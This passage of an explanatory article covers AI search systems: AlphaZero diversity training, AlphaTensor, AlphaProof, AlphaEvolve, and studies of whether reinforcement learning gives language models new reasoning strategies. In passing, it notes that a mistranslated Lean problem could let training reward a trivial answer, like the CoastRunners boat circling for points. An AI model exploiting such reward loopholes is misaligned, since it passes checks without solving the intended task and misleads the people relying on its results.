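The simplest remedy for positions that self-play never visits is to start games from them. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero on 53 positions, which were puzzles by the mathematician Roger Penrose and extensions of them. In one Penrose puzzle, Black has far more material, but the pieces are so badly blocked that a sensible White player can easily draw. They also used 15 other puzzles known to confuse chess programs.

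In a small training setup, AlphaZero solved 4% of the Penrose set and 12% of the others. When half of its self-play games began from the puzzles, without the solutions, it solved 96% and 76%. So the network could learn the right answers, but ordinary self-play had not given it the experience it needed to do so.

However, training on the puzzles helped AlphaZero mainly with similar positions. When Zahavy and colleagues withheld 17 positions at random, it solved 88% of them, because it had trained on close variations. It solved only 12% when they withheld one of Penrose's original positions and all its variations.

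Nobody can list every strange position in advance, so Zahavy and colleagues trained a team of ten players that would reach different positions on their own. All ten share one network, which receives the player's number as an extra input. Player 0 learns only to win. The others also earn a reward for placing their pieces differently:

$$r_i = \left(1 - \left(\frac{\lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^{3}\right)\,\phi \cdot (\psi_i - \psi_j)$$

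Here φ records where the pieces stand in the current position, ψᵢ is the average of φ over player i's games, and j is the teammate whose average is closest. When the two averages are less than ℓ₀ apart, player i is rewarded for putting pieces where j seldom has them. The reward is zero at ℓ₀ and changes sign beyond it, which pulls the players back together. Without this limit, players tend to become different but play badly.

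To solve a puzzle, every player runs its own search, and a fixed rule chooses one of them from the search statistics. The main test used a larger training setup and 100 million simulations per search:

| Puzzles | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Player chosen by the rule | At least one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge set (15) | 30.0% | 42.2% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Penrose set (53) | 45.3% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
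| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0% | 68.4% | 77.6% | 84.2% |

On the first two sets, choosing among the players was no better than always using player 0. The clearest gain was on the 200 Hard Talkchess puzzles, where the chosen player's solve rate was about 12 percentage points higher than AlphaZero's. The last column is an upper limit because it assumes the right player is already known. All these figures come from a single training run, and the gain on the challenge set is only about two puzzles.

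The team trained on the same total number of games as AlphaZero but ran ten searches per puzzle instead of one. Extra attempts explain only part of the gain. In the smaller, five-player setup, the different players together solved more puzzles than the best player did with the same number of searches. In games against AlphaZero from 74 openings, player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger, and choosing the best player for each opening raised the lead to 50.

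The computer scientist Allison Liemhetcharat, who was not on the project, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With ‘Artificial Brainstorming’* that a larger population makes it more likely that at least one player has trained on something similar. The results are consistent with this, including the nearly half of the Penrose set that no player solved. Stockfish 15, a conventional chess program with a small neural network, solved 57% of that set, slightly more than the whole team, so diversity is not the only way to close such gaps.

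### Shallow patterns, or gaps that every learner has?

These failures may mean that the programs learned surface patterns. KataGo's evaluation changed when a ring was broken, even though the break made no difference to the game. Training on one kind of ring helped little with the next, as did training on one family of Penrose positions with the other. A player who understood why a surrounded group dies, or why a blocked position is drawn, would not need separate training for every variation.

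The other reading is that any learner with limited experience has gaps, including people. Zahavy and colleagues make this comparison. Backgammon experts opened with an inferior move for thirty years, and Go players taught their students to avoid shoulder hits on the fifth line. People don't clearly have the advantage in Nim either. Few would find the binary rule just by playing, and most who know it learned it from somebody else. It was published in 1901 by the mathematician Charles Bouton, who worked it out by reasoning rather than from a record of wins and losses.

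Both readings can be true, since a learner can have unavoidable gaps and also repair them badly. A gap in KataGo is weak evidence of shallow learning, because nobody has trained an attacker for millions of games against one unchanging human, and such an attacker might well find something equally embarrassing. The failed repairs are stronger evidence, because KataGo still lost to new variants of the ring after training on many examples, while a novice who hears about the ring once can avoid all of them.

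Even this comparison favours people somewhat, because the novice gets an explanation in words and KataGo gets only positions and results. A professional would probably also have become suspicious after the second game against Pelrine's plan. KataGo's weights stay fixed while it plays, so the program on KGS faced the plan fifteen times without being able to learn from its losses.

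## Turning algorithms and proofs into games

KataGo's defeats by the ring attack depended on an opponent who played in a way almost nobody else did. Many problems in mathematics and programming need no opponent, because an *automatic checker*, a program that decides whether an answer is correct, can judge every attempt. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* explains that mathematics demands absolute correctness, so a mathematical discovery made by AI needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert to certify it.

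When a program can check the answers, the search for an algorithm or a proof becomes a single-player game. The player makes moves towards a correct answer, and the score favours answers that are short or fast. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) used this idea to look for quicker ways to multiply matrices.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

A matrix is a grid of numbers. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices is

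$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ c & d\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} e & f\\ g & h\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix} ae+bg & af+bh\\ ce+dg & cf+dh\end{pmatrix}$$

which takes eight multiplications and four additions. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven multiplications are enough:

$$\begin{aligned} m_1&=(a+d)(e+h) & m_2&=(c+d)\,e & m_3&=a\,(f-h) & m_4&=d\,(g-e)\\ m_5&=(a+b)\,h & m_6&=(c-a)(e+f) & m_7&=(b-d)(g+h) \end{aligned}$$

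Adding and subtracting these products gives all four entries of the answer. For example, the top right entry is m₃ + m₅ = (af − ah) + (ah + bh). The ah terms cancel, leaving af + bh.

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, which isn't worthwhile if the letters stand for single numbers. But they can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix. Adding two blocks with m rows and columns takes m² operations, while multiplying them in the usual way takes about 2m³, so for large blocks, avoiding one multiplication saves more work than the extra additions create. The same method can then be used to multiply the blocks. Two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns can be halved ten times, so multiplying them takes 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, multiplications of single numbers, compared with 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, using the usual method.

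For n × n matrices, the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81, instead of n³. The lowest exponent that any method can reach or approach is called ω. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries to fill in.

### A game of subtraction

Fawzi, Balog and colleagues describe AlphaTensor's game in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022). The board is a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional grid of numbers. For 2 × 2 matrices, it is a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Each cell stands for one entry from each matrix and one entry of the answer. It starts as a 1 if the product of the first two entries is one of the terms added to get the third, and as a 0 otherwise. The cube therefore starts with eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the usual method.

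A move consists of three lists of numbers, u, v and w. The game multiplies them together and subtracts the result from the board:

$$S_{ijk} \leftarrow S_{ijk} - u_i\,v_j\,w_k$$

Each move corresponds to one multiplication in the algorithm. The list u defines a combination of entries from the first matrix, v defines one from the second, and w determines which entries of the answer include their product. The player has to bring every cell to 0 and loses a point for each move. If seven moves achieve this, they give an algorithm with seven multiplications, and its correctness follows from the arithmetic.

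The usual method clears the board in eight moves, each removing a single 1. Strassen's moves look much worse at first. His product m₃ = a(f − h) has two terms and contributes to two entries of the answer, so the move changes four cells. It turns one 1 into 0 and three 0s into 1 or −1, leaving ten non-zero cells instead of eight. A player who always cleared as many cells as possible would never choose it. The move helps only because later moves clear several cells at once.

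AlphaTensor is based on AlphaZero. One network suggests moves and estimates how many more are needed to finish the game, and a tree search uses both outputs to choose a move. Fawzi and colleagues had to make several changes to AlphaZero because this game has far more possible moves per turn than Go. For 4 × 4 matrices, there are about 280 trillion possible moves even when every number in the lists is 0 or 1, so the network generates a sample of moves instead of giving each one a probability.

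They also replaced the average result in the search with a more optimistic estimate. An algorithm only has to be found once, so a line of play that usually fails but occasionally does very well is worth pursuing, whereas a Go player wants a move that wins reliably.

Breaking a tensor into a few simple pieces is very hard, but adding up random pieces is easy and produces a tensor with a known solution. Fawzi and colleagues made 5 million examples this way and trained the network on them as well as on its own games. The mixture worked much better than either source alone. For variety, they also rewrote the starting board in about 100,000 mathematically equivalent forms. A solution to any of them can be converted back into a solution to the original.

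### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method without having seen it. For 4 × 4 matrices, using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Terms that occur twice therefore cancel, but they would remain as errors in ordinary arithmetic.

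Within those limits, this is about as clear as a discovery can be. Researchers had looked for an improvement for fifty years, so the method was certainly rare, and its advantage can be confirmed by counting multiplications. Errors in AlphaTensor's network could have made it miss a better algorithm, but they could not have let a wrong one pass the check. KataGo's network lacked this protection because it was tested only against another copy of itself.

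In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 one with 76 multiplications instead of 80. By combining its small algorithms, Fawzi and colleagues improved the record for more than 70 matrix sizes, with dimensions up to 12. They also gave the program a related problem, multiplying a vector by a matrix whose entries below the diagonal are the negatives of their mirror images above it. They noticed a pattern in its solutions for small sizes and proved that it works for every size, with about half as many multiplications as the best earlier method.

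The practical gains were smaller. Used recursively, the 47-multiplication method gives an exponent of 2.778. Theorists had already reached about 2.373, though with methods that are useless for matrices of any realistic size. Communications of the ACM called the results more theoretical than practical. When Fawzi and colleagues rewarded speed on a particular chip, AlphaTensor did find algorithms that ran faster than Strassen's on that chip, but algorithms tuned for one chip did less well on another.

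AlphaTensor also needed a lot of computing power. Training took a week on 64 TPU cores, with 1,600 more processes playing the games. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023), which presents a rival method, points out that Fawzi and colleagues do not say how long the trained program must run to find an algorithm. Within a week of AlphaTensor's publication, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had cut its 96 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 to 95, a result discussed in the MetaFilter post *AI Has Not Put Human Mathematicians Out of Work Yet* (2022).

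### A sorting routine with one instruction fewer

DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) built short programs for sorting a few numbers. Each move added one processor instruction, and the score depended on whether the program sorted its test inputs and on how short or fast it was. AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers had 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the existing routine, and its program for five numbers had 42, compared with 46. The developers of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, added AlphaDev's routines to their C++ library.

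AlphaDev found a way to leave out a step when sorting three numbers. Once the program has compared B and C and put the smaller one in B, the smallest of all three must be the smaller of A and B, so the program no longer has to consider C. AlphaDev's developers compared the trick to move 37 because leaving out the step looks like a mistake.

The comparison with AlphaGo is generous to AlphaDev. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave the original code to the language model GPT-4 and reported that it removed the same instruction. He knew there was something to remove, which made the task much easier. But Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack later generated equally short routines by enumerating programs, without any learning. AlphaDev's code was new and useful, but finding it did not require reinforcement learning. Simpler methods had failed at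 Go for decades, but hardly anyone had tried them on these sorting routines.

### Proofs as a game

A game like AlphaTensor's can show that 47 multiplications are enough, but only a proof can show that 46 are too few. DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, also turns proving into a game. Its simulator is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument.

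The state of the game is the list of statements still to be proved. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One possible move is to split this goal into two easier ones, one for even n and one for odd n. Lean rejects any move that doesn't follow logically, and the player wins when no goals are left. As in AlphaTensor's game, the player loses a point for each move, so shorter proofs score better.

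AlphaProof's network suggests the next step and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search tries the alternatives. The search has to change when a step splits a goal into several cases, because every case has to be proved, whereas a Go player needs only one good move. It therefore scores a split by its hardest case.

The network started with some human knowledge from mathematical text, code and existing Lean proofs. It then learned from its own successful proofs, which required far more problems than people had written in Lean. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Many of the translations were wrong, but the program could still learn from them, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that it can try to prove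 or disprove.

For very hard problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and continued training on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of about 600 contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some problems took it up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

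That last step matters because Lean checks the proof of a statement but not whether the statement is the one people meant. For instance, Lean's standard library defines 1/0 as 0. If a translator forgets to exclude division by zero, a hard problem may have a trivial answer, and training would reward that answer just as CoastRunners rewarded the circling boat.

### Letting a language model propose the programs

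AlphaTensor could do nothing but multiply matrices and solve closely related problems. AlphaEvolve, described by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, is more general because its moves are changes to ordinary computer code. A user supplies a starting program and a checker that scores any version of it. The system then repeats a short loop:

1. It picks a few earlier programs that scored well or differ from the rest.
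2. It shows them, with their scores, to a language model and asks for an improvement.
3. It runs the new program and scores it.
4. It stores the program and its score for later rounds.

This is an evolutionary search in which the language model proposes mutations and the checker selects among them. The language model is useful because its changes to code often make sense, whereas random changes nearly always break the code.

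For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve improved a standard program that searches for algorithms by making many small numerical adjustments. The checker ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. After 15 rounds of changes, which included adding noise and pushing the numbers towards whole or half values, the evolved program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Because complex numbers include ordinary numbers, the method works for those too, unlike AlphaTensor's method with 47 multiplications.

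AlphaEvolve's method was the first with 48 multiplications that can be applied recursively, a condition that Novikov and colleagues put in a footnote and that accounts of this result often leave out. People already knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those cannot be applied recursively to blocks because they swap the order of factors. Blocks are themselves matrices, for which XY and YX usually differ.

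Like AlphaGo, AlphaEvolve uses a neural network to narrow an enormous number of options to a few promising ones. The computer tests these, and the search returns to those that did well. But AlphaEvolve has no value network, so it has to run each program to find out how good the program is. It also has no self-play and doesn't learn in the way AlphaGo Zero did. As *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains, the process uses an already trained language model without training it further on the problem. The search's progress is stored only in its collection of programs, so the next problem starts with the same language model. The ideas in the mutations come largely from human writing and code, which AlphaGo Zero was not trained on.

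It isn't clear how much the evolutionary part contributes. When Novikov and colleagues gave the language model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tested. But *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simpler methods can perform about as well.

One of AlphaEvolve's results also had to work outside its simulator. Google needed a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines, and AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules on a simulation built from records of Google's data centres. If a job would use a share c of a machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, the winning rule gives the machine the score

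$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and sends the job to the machine with the highest score. The two fractions add up to least when c and m are equal. A machine where the job would take 20% of each scores −2.4, while one where it would take 10% of the processing power and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. The rule thus avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors stand idle. After Google adopted it, measurements in the real data centres confirmed the simulation, with an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity recovered. Novikov and colleagues preferred this to a policy network partly because engineers can read the formula and predict what it will do.

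### The exponent is 9/4

AlphaEvolve also played a small part in the search for ω. For forty years, all improvements had come from the laser method, an indirect way of designing algorithms for huge matrices. Its latest form requires solving a large numerical optimisation problem. Any valid solution proves an upper limit on ω, and solutions can be checked reliably. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) solved a version with 7 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 25,000 in earlier work. This lowered the limit by 0.000097, and the reduction grew to 0.000162 after AlphaEvolve improved the optimisation program.

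Two months later, an internal OpenAI model lowered the limit by about 750 times as much.

| Date | Limit on ω | Growth in work when n doubles | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 8 times | Usual method |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 7 times | Strassen |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | 5.174 times | Laser method |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 5.174 times | Laser method, with help from AlphaEvolve |
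| October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.757 times | OpenAI's model |

The October proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials instead of refining the laser method. It is 13 pages long, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), and shows that fast algorithms exist without constructing one. Other researchers soon filled in much of what was missing. In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) simplified the proof and extended it from complex numbers to every number system with the usual four operations. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) shows how to build explicit algorithms with exponents as close to 9/4 as desired. Like Strassen's algorithm, each uses a method for multiplying matrices of a fixed size and applies it recursively to the blocks of larger matrices.

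Each of these methods is, in principle, a winning sequence of moves in AlphaTensor's game, but for matrices far larger than any it played with. A method for 4 × 4 matrices would have to use only about 23 multiplications to reach an exponent of 2.25, and the best known uses 47. A more thorough search of small matrix sizes would probably never have revealed the answer.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that the ingredients of the October argument cannot give a bound on ω below 9/4. Whether other ingredients could remained open, and many researchers expected ω to be 2. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof by its model that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. This rules out the exponent of 2 that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed in a September preprint.

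The proof works by contradiction. It uses the task of checking whether a list contains any item twice, which seems unrelated to matrices. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that if matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, one could compress many list-checking circuits into a single smaller one. Repeating the compression would produce a circuit smaller than the proof shows to be possible.

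OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean. Kasanmascheff writes that it covers algorithms that use division, while iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that it covers only algorithms without division. The difference does not affect ω, because Strassen showed in the 1970s that division cannot lower the exponent. The result sets a limit and provides no new algorithm, so it won't speed up any computer.

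OpenAI has not named the model that found the two proofs and has released little information about how it did so. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* quotes the company describing the collection as "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers". Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, said the model had been working on the lower limit since the October release, which would be about seven weeks. None of these accounts explains how OpenAI trained it, whether the model used tree search or evolutionary search, or how many attempts failed. Reinforcement learning may have contributed to the proofs, but no published evidence shows that self-play or a search like AlphaGo's did.

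Lean can check every step of a proof, but it doesn't identify which steps are important. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT were reading the November proof when they noticed that an intermediate step answered another old question. The step shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats must grow faster than the length of the list. Researchers had been trying to prove a limit of this kind for general circuits since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed it.

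## Whether language models trained by trial and error find new strategies

OpenAI has not explained how it trained the model that found the exponent of matrix multiplication, but researchers have studied many smaller language models that learn by trial and error. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written, which produces an imitation policy for writing called the *base model*.

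Developers can then train it further on problems with an automatic checker, such as maths questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes the probability of each answer according to its *advantage*:

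$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model most needs a new approach on such problems.

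Unlike self-play, this training has no opponent that improves with the learner. It compares each answer only with the model's other answers, so people have to supply harder problems as the model improves. The checker replaces the simulator, though it usually scores only the finished answer.

The starting policy differs even more. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but a language model has to start from human text because random tokens would almost never form a correct solution. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this start also limits the model, because answers unlike the human text are usually nonsense and training discourages them. AlphaGo Zero could also learn from a search that was stronger than its network, while GRPO can reward only what the model generates.

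### Sharpening and pass@k

Researchers disagree about what this training achieves. Some say it only *sharpens* the model, making it more likely to give answers it could already produce. Others say it leads to solutions the base model would practically never reach.

Sharpening alone can greatly improve a model's scores. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30% and each of seven wrong answers 10%. It is wrong 70% of the time, even though the correct answer is its most likely one. Raising every probability to the fourth power and rescaling them to add up to 1 increases the correct answer's probability to 92%. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharpen Without Search* that sampling from such a sharpened distribution improves reasoning without changing the model's weights.

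To tell sharpening from discovery, researchers give the base model many attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

An answer with a chance of 0.001 per attempt appears at least once in 1,000 attempts with a probability of about 63%. In practice nobody knows p, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k contains at least one of them:

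$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%.

Suppose training raises a model's chance of giving the correct answer to a problem from 0.001 to 0.5. Anyone with a way to check answers could have found the correct one by sampling the base model a few thousand times, so for them the training mainly saves computation. The improvement matters much more to a user who can't check answers, because they would have had to pick the one correct answer out of about a thousand.

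Move 37 had an even lower prior probability, about 0.0001. Ten thousand samples from AlphaGo's imitation policy would have included it with a probability of about 63%, yet it would be odd to credit that policy with the discovery, since it had no means of telling that the move was good. The hard part in Go was evaluating the move. In a maths problem with a checker, evaluation is easy and the hard part is writing the solution at all. A solution can also run to thousands of tokens, so its initial probability may be far too low for any affordable number of attempts. Training that makes such a solution likely has discovered something, at least from the model's point of view. (Nearly all the problems in these experiments have answers that people already know, so the solutions are seldom new to human experts.)

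### The case for sharpening

Yue and colleagues compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and questions about images. Most of the maths models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 7, 14 or 32 billion weights. The models were given up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts.

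In a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others. After 450 training steps, the share of test problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) had risen from 10.2% to 28.3%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) had fallen from 69.1% to 63.9%. At 128 problems per step, the model had gone through the training set about 29 times, so some of the fall in pass@256 may come from too much repetition.

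When k is large, a model can also get the right answer by luck. Answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it solved. They found a valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Coding showed the same pattern as maths, even though guesses almost never pass a full set of tests.

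Yue and colleagues have less evidence for their claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. But they used only two problems to test whether the base model assigns a high probability to the trained model's answers.

### ProRL and a stricter test

The *ProRL* study (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises it as arguing that longer training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model cannot solve even after extensive sampling.

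In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested ProRL's 1.5-billion-weight model and three others on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each problem. The table gives each model's lead over its own starting model, in percentage points.

| Model | Weights | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 |
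| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Of the models with 7 billion weights, AceReason stayed ahead of its starting model, and Skywork-OR1 fell behind by so little that the difference could easily be chance. The two small models, including ProRL's, fell behind by too much for chance to be a likely explanation. ProRL's model therefore did worse overall on these problems than its starting model, though it may still have solved some that its starting model could not.

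Yang also retested four of the models from Yue and colleagues' study. All four fell behind their base models somewhere between 25 and 74 attempts, but none of the losses remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. These tests could easily miss a small loss, so they weaken the original evidence without refuting it. An 8,000-token limit on answer length also made DeepScaleR look better than it was, because it cut off 31% of the starting model's answers and only 12% of DeepScaleR's.

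Training affected individual problems very differently. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Across the models, the entire drop in performance at large k came from 2% to 3% of the problems that the starting model could solve. On these problems, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Many equally hard problems became several times easier.

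Sharpening can produce both outcomes. If the correct answer has a probability of 20%, one wrong answer has 40% and four other wrong answers have 10% each, raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 100% cuts the correct answer to 6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and can do harm when it isn't.

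The lost solutions may be recoverable. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. The trained models had mostly stopped choosing certain opening steps but could still complete solutions that began with them. Changes aimed at the opening steps recovered up to 38% of the range of solutions without lowering pass@1.

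### Solutions the starting model could not reach

Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the best evidence of discovery, because they built a task in which they could check every step. They invented a language of 20 symbols with rules for replacing a symbol with a longer string, and trained a small model from scratch on single replacements in both directions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to a particular symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, the ordinary solution of making one replacement at a time needed more tokens than that.

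The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model learned to solve such problems within 16 attempts. It did this by combining steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could go straight from "bae" to "a". These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training and later outnumbered the single steps. The reward depended on the format and the final symbol, so invalid shortcuts could also have earned it, but the model mostly learned valid ones.

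For comparison, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained another copy to imitate only its own successful answers. This copy improved faster at first but then stalled. A model that imitates successful answers also learns any invalid steps in them, whereas GRPO makes a step less likely if it appears more often in failures than in successes.

They then tried simplifying logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model with 4 billion weights. They disguised the names of the logical operations and first taught the model to remove one operation at a time. At that stage, it rarely solved the problems that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each problem. It also used one kind of shortcut that its training had never shown or required, and applied it correctly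 in seven of nine circuits.

This is hard to explain as sharpening, where training only makes the model more likely to give complete answers it could already produce. However, the problems were out of the starting model's reach partly because of the length limit, and with more space it might have solved many of them by ordinary steps. The trained model found shorter routes, and any logician would recognise the ones in the circuits.

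A larger model improved on a more practical task. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-weight model to write computer-testable conditions that a program's output must satisfy. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model had failed, and failed one that the starting model had solved. The starting model might have solved some of those 33 with more attempts, since an answer with a 0.2% chance of appearing per attempt has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 256 attempts. But the trained model solved more problems with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256.

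Both sides may be describing the same process at different scales. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 20-step solution about once in 1,250 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises this to 95%, the model completes it 36% of the time. For a 100-step solution, the chance rises from about 3 in 10 quadrillion to 0.6%, which gives reinforcement learning enough successes to build on. The model can then produce complete solutions that nobody could have obtained by sampling from the base model, even though training only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

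A model's gains at large k can come partly from another model's ideas. Cai and colleagues raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve and trained it on a teacher model's solutions before the reinforcement learning, so the teacher supplied at least some of the new ideas.

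### Do these results apply to the largest models?

The models in these studies have at most 32 billion weights, and most have far fewer. Companies rarely release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on them. A company's choice of training stages could also matter as much as the number of weights. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when applied directly to a partly trained base model, but lowered it when the same model had first learned from worked examples.

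Larger models may discover more new strategies. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' invented language, shortcuts emerged reliably only if the earlier training had included chains of simplifying steps. A large model has been trained on many more procedures that it could combine. Models that use tools over many turns can also learn from results during an attempt. Yue and colleagues suggest this as a way past the limits they found.

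The strongest models have proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, so their output isn't limited to solutions in human text. This does not settle the dispute about training, because nobody has published how often the base versions of those models would produce the same proofs. A few hundred attempts by a 7-billion-weight model at school competition problems are poor evidence of how often they would.

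### Self-play between language models

Self-play could remove the need for people to supply problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both set coding tasks and solve them, while the programming language Python checked the answers. The solver had to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program from examples. The task-setter's reward was

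$$r = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if the solver always or never succeeds}\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where r̄ is the solver's success rate. A task that the solver manages once in eight attempts earns 0.875, so the task-setter learns to look for tasks that are only just possible.

The process began with a single program that returned its input unchanged. A coding model with 7 billion weights improved its average score on standard maths and coding tests from 40.2% to 50.4%, and its maths score from 23.9% to 39.1%. The average gain was 5.7 percentage points for a model with 3 billion weights and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote a plan in the comments of its programs and used trial and error to find inputs,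 as human programmers do.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple trading game. Because the first player often has an advantage, training compared each result with the average for that player's role. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out any reasoning. Training only on games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across eight tests of maths and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. A copy trained to imitate a larger model's play in 25,000 games reached 39.7%.

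Liu and colleagues found examples of three habits that carried over from the games to maths: working through cases, calculating expected values and looking for patterns. These are standard techniques, and the base model's training text surely included them. Some of the gain may come from learning to write orderly answers, which base models often fail to do. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points.

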